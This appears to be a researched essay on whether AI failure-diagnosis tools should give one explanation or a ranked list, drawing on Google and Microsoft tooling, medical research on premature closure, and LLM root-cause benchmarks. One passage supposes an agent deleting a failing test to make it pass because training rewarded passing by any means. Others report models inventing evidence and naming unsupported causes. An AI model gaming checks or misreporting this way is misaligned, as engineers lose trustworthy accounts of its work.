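# Should an AI that diagnoses a failure report one explanation or several?

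## What a diagnosis is, and what it means to report several

A diagnosis is an explanation of why something went wrong, inferred from the traces the failure left. Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can now diagnose software failures by searching a system's records, reading its code and running tests on it. An engineer who gets up at night to fix a broken service may find that an AI system has already written a diagnosis. It may name one cause, or it may list several possible causes with the evidence for and against each and let the engineer decide. Scientists were already arguing about the choice between one explanation and several in the nineteenth century, and software companies now build tools of both kinds.

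### Detecting a failure and explaining it

Suppose customers who press "pay" on an online shop's checkout page start getting an error page with the code 500, which a web server returns when something has gone wrong on its own side. A monitoring program counts these errors and alerts the engineer on duty when the count passes a threshold. The rise in errors is an *anomaly*, an observation that departs from what the system should do. The program detected it by counting, but explaining it requires a claim about what produced the errors.

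That claim can stop too early in the chain of causes. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, lists error codes like these as a symptom and a database that refuses connections as a possible cause. But the database may be refusing connections because last week's release of the shop's program opens them and never closes them. In that case the faulty release is the *root cause*, the fault that started the failure, and the refusals are another symptom. Google defines a root cause as something that, once fixed, leaves you confident that the same thing won't happen again in the same way. Restarting the database would bring the checkout page back, but it wouldn't give you that confidence, because the program would still leave connections open. Where to stop also depends on whose job it is. Slow database reads are a symptom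 to the engineer who looks after the database and a cause to the one who looks after the website.

Detection has its own problems, because unusual behavior is not always a fault. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google uses AI in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping its services running. It notes that the launch of a new feature or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure in the statistics. In the investigation tool it describes, detecting anomalies is the most basic of four capabilities and identifying root causes is the highest.

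### Why the same evidence fits several causes

The shop's log records thousands of times that the program could not reach the database. That line could come from a database that refuses connections, a broken network between the two machines, or a wrong password. Software can fail in a great many ways, but most of them produce one of a few symptoms, such as errors, slowness or missing data, and the instruments record the symptom. An observation that would follow from either of two causes can't help tell them apart, however well it fits each. To distinguish a slow database from a slow network, the Google handbook recommends measuring the database's speed both from the web server and from inside the database.

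Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, from the same handbook, describes a real case involving an app that a team inside the company ran on App Engine, Google's service for hosting other people's programs. One Saturday the app's response time rose nearly tenfold, and its processor use nearly quadrupled. The engineers first ruled out the two usual causes. Traffic had jumped only briefly, while the slowness went on for days, and nobody had released code or changed a configuration that day. Then a developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one type of database query, which often means the database lacks a suitable index. A missing index would explain the data, and the team could fix it by adding one.

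The index theory was wrong. It could not explain why images that never used that database had also slowed down. The cause was an old bug in the app's access control. Every visit to one path created a permission record, and the app checked all of these records on every request. An automated security scanner had created thousands of them in half an hour.

The true cause was on nobody's first list, so having several candidates would not have been enough by itself. Diagnoses of this kind inform a decision, which sometimes has to be made before the cause is known. The team that owned the app had a public launch the following week, so the engineers advised it to move to more powerful machines. This brought the response time down to an acceptable level, and the search for the cause continued afterwards.

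### Code, outages and AI models

A bug in a single program is usually the easiest failure to diagnose. The engineer has the code, an error message and often a test that fails every time, and can change one line and run the program again.

A large online service consists of many programs that call one another, so a failure may begin in one and appear in another. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser from the same Google group, gives reasons why diagnosis is getting harder: services are spread over more locations and more kinds of hardware, they change constantly, and they contain far more code now that AI helps to write it. Engineers often cannot repeat the failure either, because the system may have to be in a rare state before it breaks, or a second outage may do too much damage.

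The third setting is the behaviour of AI models themselves. Suppose an engineer asks an *agent*, a language model that works in steps and uses tools, to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. The instruction may have been ambiguous, the agent may have had reason to treat the test as obsolete, or its training may have rewarded passing tests by any means. Each explanation accounts for the deletion but calls for a different repair. The same difficulty arises when researchers study the numbers a model computes. They might find a pattern that appears whenever the model gives false answers. That pattern could help produce the false answers, or it could just appear whenever the model is asked about subjects it tends to get wrong.

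### One account or a ranked list

A *candidate cause* is a possible explanation that nobody has yet ruled out. A report can commit to one of them, or it can present a *candidate list*, usually in order of likelihood. For the online shop, a single account might read as follows:

> The checkout errors began at 14:05 because the database has reached its limit on simultaneous connections and is refusing new ones. Restart the database and raise the limit.

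A candidate list for the same failure, with invented evidence and percentages, might look like this:

| Candidate cause | Probability | Evidence for | Evidence against | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The database is refusing connections | 55% | Orders have been heavy since noon | The database's own log has no warning about its limit | Log in to the database from the shop's server |
| 2. The network between the two servers has failed | 25% | Technicians worked on the cabling at 13:50 | Neighbouring servers respond normally | Ping the database server (send it a short message that it should return) |
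| 3. The shop's program has an old password | 10% | Someone changed the password yesterday | Logins went on working for twenty hours | Compare the two passwords |
| None of these | 10% | | | |

Both reports put the same cause first, but they differ in what happens if that cause is wrong. The *operator*, the person who reads the diagnosis and decides what to do, may restart a healthy database if the report gives only one explanation. With the list, the operator knows from the start that the network is another possible cause and has an easy way to check it. However, the list takes longer to read during an outage and gives a less definite answer.

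Google has built tools that report one explanation and tools that can report several. Its own engineers use Incident Hypothesis, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe as offering "a single, credible lead" together with steps for checking it. In a controlled comparison, the tool cut the average time needed to contain an incident by 10%. The comparison measured the benefit of the assistance as a whole, so it doesn't show whether one lead works better than several. Customers who rent Google's computers get a different tool. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot issues with Gemini Cloud Assist investigations*, it can offer several root causes as hypotheses when there is uncertainty, each on a card that describes the possible problem and gives steps that either fix it or help to confirm or refute it.

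Microsoft's *Deep Investigation* tests candidate explanations before the operator has to. An agent forms two to four hypotheses, checks up to three at a time, and marks each as validated, invalidated or inconclusive. In Microsoft's example, an orders page returns error 500. The agent invalidates the first hypothesis, a bad release, because the last release was three days old and the errors had been occurring for only thirty minutes. It validates the second, an overloaded database, because the database was at 98% of its capacity and queries were taking four times as long as normal. An overloaded database is still only an intermediate cause, and the agent goes on to trace the load to one slow query on the orders table.

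### Differential diagnosis

The list of explanations is modeled on the *differential diagnosis* in medicine, which is both the set of diseases that could explain a patient's condition and the procedure for working through them. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2019), in *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, describe the procedure as two linked steps. In the first, generation, the doctor quickly matches what the patient presents against remembered pictures of diseases, mostly by recognition, and several candidates come to mind. In the second, evaluation, the doctor goes through the candidates slowly and judges how well the findings support each.

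If a doctor evaluating the candidate diagnoses finds something that none of them explains, the doctor goes back and generates more. One doctor interviewed by Chew and colleagues saw a man who seemed to have an ordinary nose and throat infection, then wondered why he was in a wheelchair. The family mentioned only when asked that he had suddenly lost the ability to walk about two hours earlier. A doctor can also fail to generate the right candidate because a fact is missing. For example, if a patient has heavy sweating, chest discomfort and a raised temperature, a doctor who never learns that the patient has taken cocaine may never think of the heart damage it can cause. In medicine, premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it and considering the plausible alternatives.

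The checklist these doctors were trying out includes the question "What else?", but an earlier question is whether the patient could have anything that threatens life or limb. A differential therefore depends on severity as well as likelihood. An improbable disease can deserve an early check because missing it would kill the patient. In software, too, a small chance that a fault is destroying data may matter more than a large chance that it is slowing down a page.

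### Chamberlin and Platt

The general argument for considering several explanations comes from the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), he compared the investigator with a parent. Anyone who has thought of an original explanation grows fond of it and becomes biased without noticing. The investigator lingers over facts that fit, neglects those that don't, and forces the theory and the facts to fit each other. Chamberlin thought that holding the explanation provisionally was no protection, since a "working hypothesis" easily becomes a ruling one. His remedy was for the investigator to become the parent of a whole family of explanations, drawing up every reasonable one at the outset and developing them side by side. Each would suggest its own tests, and the investigator would notice facts that a single line of inquiry misses.

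Chamberlin supported this with experience and examples, not experiments, and his account rests on a human emotion. Measurement is needed to show whether language models behave as though they had a favourite explanation. His second reason does not depend on affection. People who find one cause tend to stop looking, even though that cause may be a minor part of the whole. His example was the basins of the Great Lakes. Some geologists attributed them to old river valleys, others to excavation by glaciers, and others to a downward bend in the earth's crust. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed. Computer failures can also have several causes, and the Google handbook notes that each root cause of an incident needs repair. Several explanations can therefore be either rivals, of which one is right, or parts of a single complex account. A list that does not make clear which kind it contains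 will mislead an operator who stops after fixing the first item.

He also admitted that the method has drawbacks. Someone who weighs all the evidence carefully may waver when they ought to act, and he allowed that steadily following a worse plan can work better than wavering between good ones. Several lines of thought are also hard to put into words, because language expresses them one at a time. He applied the method to judging other people as well. Similar acts can come from different motives, and an observer who has several motives in mind is less likely to mistake the signs of one for those of another. The case of the deleted test has the same structure, whether or not a language model has anything that can be called a motive.

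What Chamberlin left loose was how to get from many hypotheses down to one. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, a lecture by an American biophysicist, supplied a routine:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude one or more of them.
3. Carry it out so that the result is clean.
4. Repeat with finer versions of whatever is left.

Platt had seen this on the blackboards of the molecular biologists Francis Crick and Sidney Brenner in Cambridge. The newest result was on the top line. Below it were two or three alternative explanations, or a list of what the experimenter might have done wrong, and below those were experiments that could rule some of them out. This is very nearly a candidate list with its tests. Platt recommended asking oneself which experiment could disprove any given explanation, and which hypothesis any given experiment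 disproves. Critics have since faulted him for idealising the fields he admired and for careless history. He also chose his examples from successes, so the lecture is better evidence that the routine is workable than that it makes some sciences move faster.

A *discriminating test* is an observation whose expected result differs between candidate causes. A ping from the shop's server is one, because it should fail if the network is down and succeed if the database is merely refusing connections. Real tests are seldom as clean as Platt wanted. Google warns that a firewall may block a ping from the engineer's own desk but allow one from the shop's server, which makes a healthy network look broken. Tests for faults that depend on rare timing can give only suggestive evidence.

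### Considering, reporting and using

The choice between one explanation and several involves three separate questions: whether the system considers rival causes at all, whether it reports them, and whether the reader uses them.

A system can consider several explanations but report only one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes an agent that generates several competing hypotheses at once, looks for evidence for and against each, and then converges on one root cause. AWS says the agent also shares the hypotheses it explored along with the root cause. Malesevic and Heiser require Google's agents to be able to explain which options they considered and rejected. But a record that an engineer can consult afterwards differs from a list that the engineer reads before acting. Conversely, a language model could settle on one cause and then add three more to fill out a list, without looking for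 evidence on any of the additions.

The third question is how people use the list. Google Cloud's cards keep the details of each hypothesis behind a button, and a hurried operator may press only one. Someone who reads the whole list may still give the first entry more weight than the later evidence supports, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Detecting these problems requires giving the list to operators and recording what they decide, because checking whether the true cause is on the list will not reveal them.

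## How people and language models settle on a cause too early

An AI system, a doctor or an engineer can report several causes only after considering several. The search often ends too soon, a mistake called premature closure. Most of the research on it concerns doctors.

### From an early clue to a wrong answer

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave medical students descriptions of real patients to diagnose. One was a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in the upper abdomen. Surgeons had operated on him for prostate cancer five years earlier, and nobody had recently checked whether it had come back. He smoked and drank heavily. His liver had an irregular surface, and blood tests showed it was not working properly. He had cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver.

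A student who settles on a cause too early in this case starts with the cancer, the most alarming item in the patient's history, and suspects that the tumour has returned. The student then looks for signs of a tumour and skims the rest, including the drinking. Next, the student reinterprets findings that point to other causes. An irregular liver fits cirrhosis, but someone who already suspects cancer can take it as a sign that the cancer has spread. Finally, the student writes down "recurrent prostate cancer" and stops looking for other explanations.

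Each of these steps can be reasonable by itself. A previous cancer is a good reason for suspicion, and every search has to stop at some point. A person can also anchor on an early clue without ending the search, because they may still look for another cause after a later finding. The Google engineers who suspected a missing database index left this sequence at the third step, because they didn't explain away the slow images.

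### How often doctors close early

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber and colleagues (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors by doctors in internal medicine, found through quality checks, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed the factors that contributed to each error. Seven cases were nobody's fault, and the other 93 had an average of almost six factors each. Problems with the organisation, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of all cases, and problems with the doctors' thinking contributed to 74%. Lack of knowledge was uncommon, and the most common single cause was premature closure, which means that a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis.

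Doctors often attribute their own errors to settling on a diagnosis too early. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 doctors to recall their most memorable error and say which of ten biases had contributed to it. They most often chose anchoring (60.0%) and premature closure (58.5%). On average, they attributed each error to about three biases, and nearly half of the errors happened in emergency departments. The doctors were recalling painful cases, some of them decades old, and the list of biases may have influenced their explanations.

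Researchers can also watch doctors work. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, reviewed recordings of 25 newly qualified doctors in 70 simulated emergencies, with a mannequin as the patient and actors as the staff. In one scenario the patient was barely conscious because a prescription error had caused a narcotic overdose. In another the patient was bleeding internally the day after bowel surgery. The "nurse" asked questions such as "what are you thinking?" to bring out the doctor's reasoning. Two critical care specialists then filled in a questionnaire about each recording.

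The study found anchoring in 75.7% of the sessions and premature closure in 78.6% (55 of 70). Yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, so at least 42 sessions had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis. Premature closure is often harmless because the first plausible cause is often the right one.

Anchoring still seemed harmful, since the doctors who anchored tended to take longer to reach the diagnosis. Prakash and colleagues also report that anchoring and premature closure were associated, but this is partly built into their questionnaire, because one of the two items that count towards premature closure is whether the doctor anchored on a striking feature early on.

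The most common error, which occurred in 90% of the sessions, was to find one cause and stop looking for others. The questionnaire's example is a doctor who finds a patch of the painkiller fentanyl on a patient's skin and doesn't search for a second. Chamberlin had warned against the same habit.

### Why hindsight inflates the figures

A reviewer who knows that the lawyer had cirrhosis sees the irregular liver as an obvious clue and the doctor who passed over it as careless. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that once reviewers know the outcome, they overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time.

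In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave 37 doctors eight ambiguous case descriptions and asked which biases they could see in the work of the doctor who had handled each case. The participants all belonged to a society devoted to improving diagnosis, but they could not agree on whether particular biases were present. They also reported twice as many biases when the ending of the case implied that the diagnosis had been wrong.

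Reviews of errors are also limited because they leave out correct diagnoses. If doctors accepted the first plausible diagnosis in most cases and were usually right, premature closure would appear in most errors even if it did nothing to cause them. To find out whether it does harm, researchers have to compare cases in which doctors settled early with similar cases in which they didn't. Graber's hundred cases are all errors, so they don't allow that comparison.

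Norman (2016) reviewed the research and concluded that experimenters can induce biases in doctors, but that nobody has established how much these biases contribute to real errors. The main rival explanation is that the doctors lacked knowledge. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes a study of a hundred hospital errors that attributed only about 3% of them to missing knowledge, though other researchers argue that studies of this kind underestimate its role. If bias causes the errors, doctors need to learn to recognise it, whereas if they lack knowledge, they need to learn, for instance, which findings distinguish cirrhosis from a spreading cancer. Norman found that teaching doctors to recognise biases did not reduce errors, but that helping them reorganise their knowledge had small but consistent benefits.

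### An experiment with reading times

Researchers can avoid hindsight by planting the misleading clue themselves, as Al Essa and colleagues did with 58 fourth-year students in the United Arab Emirates. They prepared three versions of each of twelve cases: one without the clue, one with it at the beginning and one with it at the end. Each student diagnosed all twelve cases, four in each version.

The researchers wanted to know how a distracting detail leads to a wrong diagnosis. If it makes students settle on a diagnosis too early, they should spend less time on the rest of the case. If it makes two diagnoses compete in their minds, they should need more time. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers put the patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens and recorded how long students spent on each. They divided the times by the number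 of words to make long and short cases comparable.

| Distracting detail | Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of cases with the error it suggests | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

When the detail came at the beginning, the students spent about 11% less time per word and made the error it suggested more than twice as often. They also read the physical examination, which came after the detail, faster, at 0.41 seconds per word instead of 0.49. The faster reading is consistent with premature closure but not with competition, which predicts slower reading.

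The detail caused nearly as many errors when it came at the end of the case, but reading time then did not differ significantly from cases without it. A clue at the end could not have made students skip the evidence before it. They read that evidence and then based their diagnosis on the last striking detail. A misleading clue can therefore cause an error without cutting the reading short, so premature closure explains only some of the errors in this experiment.

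The explanation isn't certain even for the early clue. As Al Essa and colleagues point out, students might also read faster because they are still searching, but only for confirmation of their first idea. Reading time is also a rough measure. Staal, Alsma and colleagues, who studied how long 117 hospital doctors in training took to make their diagnoses, note that slower reasoning is not necessarily more accurate. The instructions may also have made the effect larger, since they told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, to work as fast as possible and to remember that first impressions are often correct. An engineer works under similar pressure during an outage, but usually has more experience than the students.

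The students scored only 0.27 even without a distraction, which suggests that many of them didn't know the diseases well. Al Essa and colleagues think this matters because, in their earlier experiments, the biasing effect disappeared when doctors knew enough about the diseases, especially the findings that distinguish similar ones. They consider premature closure a result of becoming confident in an early, mistaken idea, rather than a bias.

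### Language models on simulated outages

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for similar mistakes in language models. They used recorded faults from two online services that researchers often use for tests: MicroSS, with 24 components, and a demonstration shop called Online Boutique, with 60. Every failure had a single known cause, because someone had deliberately introduced the fault. The model received a list of alerts, such as unusual memory use or an error in a log, and had to give three ranked answers as to which component had failed and how.

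Six models took part: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. All are open models, which a company can run on its own machines. The smallest had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the largest 104 billion. The researchers tried three ways of working:

- In the simplest, the model received the alerts and a complete map of the service, and answered in one pass.
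- In ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and using a tool, for instance to look up the alerts of one component or the connections between two.
- In Plan-and-Execute, the model first wrote a plan for the investigation, then carried it out and changed it as results came in.

DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools, so it answered only in one pass. The researchers ran 48,000 simulated failures in total. The best model, the larger Qwen 3, had both the right component and the right kind of fault among its three answers in at most 36% of the MicroSS cases and 9% of the Online Boutique cases. Guessing would give 6% and 0.4%.

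Accuracy alone doesn't explain what went wrong, so the researchers also studied the transcripts, which contained the model's reasoning and the results of its tools. They read 30 outputs and drew up a list of reasoning failures, then refined it over seven rounds with 20 more outputs in each. The final list has sixteen types:

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the investigation | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating imagined tool results as real; speculating at length; repeating the same steps; getting the arithmetic wrong |
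| Understanding software failures | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that merely reported the symptom; blaming one copy of a program when the evidence doesn't single it out; picking evidence arbitrarily |
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; placing the cause after its effect; claiming a causal link without support; relying on weak evidence; anchoring; committing a logical fallacy; contradicting oneself |

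Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then judged 3,073 of the transcripts against this list. It was told to record anchoring if the model in the transcript had considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and had gone straight to a definite cause. Abandoning a planned check without good reason also counted. For example, a model might plan to examine the machines behind three services but examine only those behind the first. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the judged transcripts, and the paper reports an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

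Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: anchoring, repetition, picking evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a contradicted belief. When one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower than when it was absent, and less than 55% as large (a relative risk below 0.55). Apart from repetition, these failures closely match the later steps of premature closure. The model looks at a narrow selection of the evidence, keeps its belief when a result contradicts it, and doesn't explore the alternatives.

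This is a correlation, so anchoring may not have caused the wrong answers. A confusing failure may lead a model both to anchor and to get the answer wrong. Differences between the models could also produce the same pattern. Llama 3.2 was prone to anchoring and related failures and had some of the lowest accuracy, while the Qwen models did better on both. The judge, GPT-5, may also have had the same trouble with hindsight as the doctors in the study by Zwaan and colleagues. It could apparently see the true cause, because its instructions were to treat that cause only as context and not to record a failure merely because the answer was wrong.

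Another part of the study comes closer to showing cause and effect. Riddell and colleagues removed one type of alert at a time and ran the models again. The models did worse without the alerts from measurements or from logs, but they usually did better without the alerts from traces, which record how programs call one another. Removing the trace alerts raised the share of fully correct answers by up to about six percentage points. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the researchers noticed that models often concentrated on the calls between programs and ignored other connections, such as which programs shared a machine. The trace alerts seem to have worked somewhat like the distracting details in the students' cases, though nobody had planted the alerts to mislead.

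### Newer models and real incidents

The models in that study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so its figures can't be applied to the strongest ones. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 950 real incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and the software company Atlassian. They removed the sentences that gave away the root cause, shortened the rest, and asked the models to name the cause.

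Most of the scoring was automatic and measured how closely an answer's wording resembled the engineers' explanation, so a wrong answer could score well. In one incident, customers could not attach files to their support requests because of a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic among Google's servers. One model's answer was that the upload function had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored well because it repeated the words of the symptom. GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than the older GPT-4.1 on the measure that compares meanings, but with this kind of scoring, that doesn't prove its diagnoses were worse.

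The researchers therefore checked 375 answers from GPT-4.1 and two open models by hand. Only 99 of them (26.4%) had the right cause, and seven of those were precise. The model declined to name a cause for lack of evidence in just 16 of the 276 wrong answers. In the others it named a cause anyway, often with invented facts or faulty reasoning.

The hand check shows a readiness to answer on little evidence, which would be a bad trait in an agent that has to decide when to stop looking. But these results don't measure anchoring, because the models had a short text and no tools, so they had no search to stop early, and in many cases the text may not have contained enough to identify the cause. The three models also date from 2025, and the researchers did not check GPT-5.2's answers by hand.

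More recent but less systematic evidence comes from engineers who use these systems at work. Alex Palcuie, whose job is to keep Anthropic's language model Claude available to its users, uses Claude itself to investigate outages. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk he gave in London in March 2026, he described a mistake that Claude made repeatedly. Claude's servers store intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. Sometimes they lose the cache and have to reprocess a great many conversations at once. The engineers' graphs then show the number of requests roughly doubling just as the errors begin.

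Every time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers, when the lost cache had caused the extra requests. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in the standing instructions that Claude reads before it starts work solved the problem for this type of outage, but he said Claude would still confuse correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations". He added that new colleagues tend to believe the capacity explanation immediately. He also found Claude "very jumpy" about root causes when it wrote reports after an incident, because it would settle on a single cause where the engineers knew of several. When he asked it what had changed shortly before an outage, it might say it had found the root cause when it had found three changes that were each worth checking.

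Palcuie also described a case in which Claude avoided settling on a cause too early. On New Year's Eve the servers began to return errors, and Claude soon traced them to a fault in the code that handles images. It kept investigating and saw from the failing requests that about 200 accounts had all started sending exactly 22 images each at roughly the same time. It then found some 4,000 accounts from the same source, most of which had never sent a request, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie admitted that he would have reported a bug in the image code and stopped there.

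One engineer's stories suggest that early closure was still a practical problem in early 2026, at a company with excellent access to its own model, and that the same model could also keep looking after it had found a plausible cause. They can't establish how often either happens. It is unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 close early less often, and the answer may differ between outages, debugging and medical cases. A model that can rerun a failing program quickly finds out when its first idea is wrong, while a model reading a patient's record has no such check.

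### Why a model might settle early

One possible reason is the way language models write. Palcuie explained in his talk that a model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text before it. Suppose an agent glances at the graphs and writes "this looks like a capacity problem". That sentence joins the graphs and logs as input for everything the agent writes afterwards. It can affect which evidence the agent gathers as well as how it reasons. An agent that has just written about capacity will probably look up the load on the servers next. The text then includes figures for server load but nothing about the state of the cache.

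A model can still abandon its first idea, since later text can contradict earlier text. There is weak evidence that early mistakes accumulate. Riddell and colleagues found slightly more reasoning failures per transcript when models worked in steps (5.1 with ReAct and 4.8 with Plan-and-Execute) than when they answered in one pass (4.6), and working in steps did not reliably make them more accurate. The researchers suggest that an early failure may lead to others. But a longer transcript also gives a model more opportunities to fail, and the small models often broke down for technical reasons. Llama 3.2, for example, hit errors such as exceeding the step limit in 77% of its Plan-and-Execute runs.

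Al Essa's design would provide a better test. Researchers could give an agent the same outage several times, with a misleading alert at the beginning, at the end or not at all, and compare what it does next. The transcript records every piece of evidence the agent looks up, so they would not need to infer anything from reading times.

Training may also encourage models to settle on a cause too early, because a reward for one correct answer gives a model no credit for keeping alternatives open. Models rarely refused in the test by Tran and colleagues, which is consistent with this, but they may simply have been following the researchers' instruction to name a cause.

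Missing knowledge could also explain much of why models settle on the wrong cause, as it might for doctors. Claude stopped misreading the graph of a lost cache once its instructions described that kind of outage, much as doctors resist a misleading clue when they know which findings separate two diseases. Riddell and colleagues found that errors in understanding software, such as blaming the component that reported a symptom, varied little between models or ways of working, which they take as a sign that the models lack knowledge of the field. If so, asking for more explanations will help only when the model knows of the right one. An agent that has never learned what happens when a server loses its cache could list five causes for the rise in requests and still leave out the true one.

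## How a single explanation steers the person who reads it

A wrong diagnosis from an AI system does damage only when somebody acts on it. The operator usually has other evidence, such as graphs, logs or gauges, that could reveal the mistake. Experiments in simulators and on screens have measured how often people use such evidence to catch wrong diagnoses.

### A display that blamed the wrong engine

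Pritchett (2001), *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*, describes an experiment that Pritchett and Davis first published in 2000. Twelve US Army helicopter pilots flew a full-motion simulator of the twin-engine UH-60 on an urgent mission to take medical staff to a crash site. The researchers set off 14 failures one after another. Each time, a new screen above the instrument panel displayed a text about the failure, which ranged from a general indication to full recovery instructions. The pilot decided what to do, and an experimenter in the second seat worked the controls as the pilot directed. The pilots responded correctly in 122 of the 132 cases that the researchers scored.

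In the last scenario the text on the screen was false. Engine 1 was failing, and engine 2 was keeping the helicopter in the air. The screen reported a broken shaft in engine 2 and told the pilot to shut that engine down. The instruments gave the pilots a way to find out, but only if they looked at the right one:

| Instrument | If engine 2's shaft had broken (the display's diagnosis) | If engine 1 was failing (the truth) |
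|---|---|---|
| Engine speed | Engine 1 lower | Engine 1 lower |
| Torque (the turning force each engine delivers) | Engine 1 high, engine 2 low | Engine 1 low, engine 2 high |

A pilot who glanced at the engine speeds would have found that they confirmed the diagnosis. The torque gauges, which every pilot had in view, could distinguish that diagnosis from other explanations.

Five of the twelve pilots ignored the screen, followed the correct procedure and flew on. Four shut down the good engine without checking the other instruments, and crashed. Two began to follow the screen by reducing the good engine's power, then noticed that the instruments disagreed and recovered. The last pilot also reduced power on the good engine, then landed without doing anything more, because he "could not resolve the conflict". Experience made no visible difference, although flying time ranged from 440 to 6,800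 hours.

The experiment had no group that faced the same failure without the false text, so it can't show exactly how many crashes the text caused. But all twelve pilots had correctly handled a similar failure, in engine 2, earlier in the session, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The pilots also had good reason to trust the screen. In the previous scenario, it had correctly warned them that a rotor blade was about to fail, which the helicopter's own warning system could not detect. The screen also gave an order along with its diagnosis, so some pilots may have obeyed the order without thinking much about the diagnosis.

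The same sequence could happen in the online shop. An engineer reads that the database has reached its connection limit and checks the database's graphs before the network. The graphs show an unusually high number of connections. That could mean the database has reached its limit, or that the shop's program keeps retrying over a broken network. Because the engineer has just read the first explanation, they take the graph as confirmation and restart the database.

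### Where the reader looks

Experiments on doctors have documented the first part of this sequence. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021), 156 medical students in Basel assessed a mannequin that played a patient having a heart attack. The patient complained of chest pain and breathlessness and said that his family doctor had sent him to hospital. The researchers randomly varied whether the family doctor had called the problem a medical emergency, a heart attack, or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The patient answered all further questions from the same script. Students who heard the wrong diagnosis got five minutes instead of four, to give them time to check it. Forty-four doctors then went through the same scenario, but with only the "medical emergency" and "pulmonary embolism" versions.

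| Participants | What the family doctor had said | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis, or ordered the heart test (ECG) that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Medical emergency | 92% | 98% |
| Students | Heart attack | 94% | 96% |
| Students | Pulmonary embolism | 27% | 54% |
| Doctors | Medical emergency | 95% | 100% |
| Doctors | Pulmonary embolism | 65% | 91% |

An answer counted as correct even if it mentioned a heart attack only as one possibility. Still, 60% of the misled students and 26% of the misled doctors gave the family doctor's diagnosis as their own. The researchers stopped the doctors' part of the trial early, at a planned check, once the difference was clear. Stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect, so the true figure for doctors may be smaller.

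The wrong diagnosis changed what the doctors examined and how they treated the patient. Those who had heard it ordered a blood test for clots more often than those who had heard no diagnosis (52% against 17%). They also examined the patient's legs, where such clots often form, more often (35% against 5%), and gave nitroglycerine, a heart drug, much less often (21% against 76%). Both groups asked roughly the same number of questions, so the suggestion had not shortened the search.

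A correct suggestion shortened the search. Students who heard "heart attack" asked a median of five questions, while those who heard no diagnosis asked seven. But the students who asked fewer questions could not have known in advance that the family doctor was right. Hearing a diagnosis also did little to make students test it. Those misled by the suggestion of a lung clot asked a median of one question about its specific symptoms or risk factors.

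Meyer and colleagues also looked at the students who reached the right diagnosis despite the misleading suggestion. These students knew no more than the others, according to a questionnaire, and did not differ in personality. But they had asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread, which are standard questions about a heart attack. Students who had listed these symptoms in the questionnaire were no more likely to ask the patient about them. This complicates the view that missing knowledge explains most diagnostic errors, since some students had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it. However, the doctors resisted the suggestion much better than the students, so expertise of some kind probably helps.

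With an AI system, the reader may also look at less of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims each and asked whether they would use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants who also got a written explanation, either of the verdict or of how certain the system was, used the documents less. They went back to the documents when the explanation seemed thin or flawed, and people who trusted the system less relied on the documents more. A written explanation thus replaces some of the checking, which works well as long as readers can tell when the explanation is bad.

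### Why explaining something makes it more believable

A reader who checks one explanation and finds evidence that fits will naturally become more confident in it. But confidence can also rise without new evidence. In psychology experiments, people who explain how something could be true, or simply imagine it, afterwards rate it as more likely than people who do neither. Hirt describes this pattern for future events, where people who explain how a hypothetical outcome might come about then consider it more probable.

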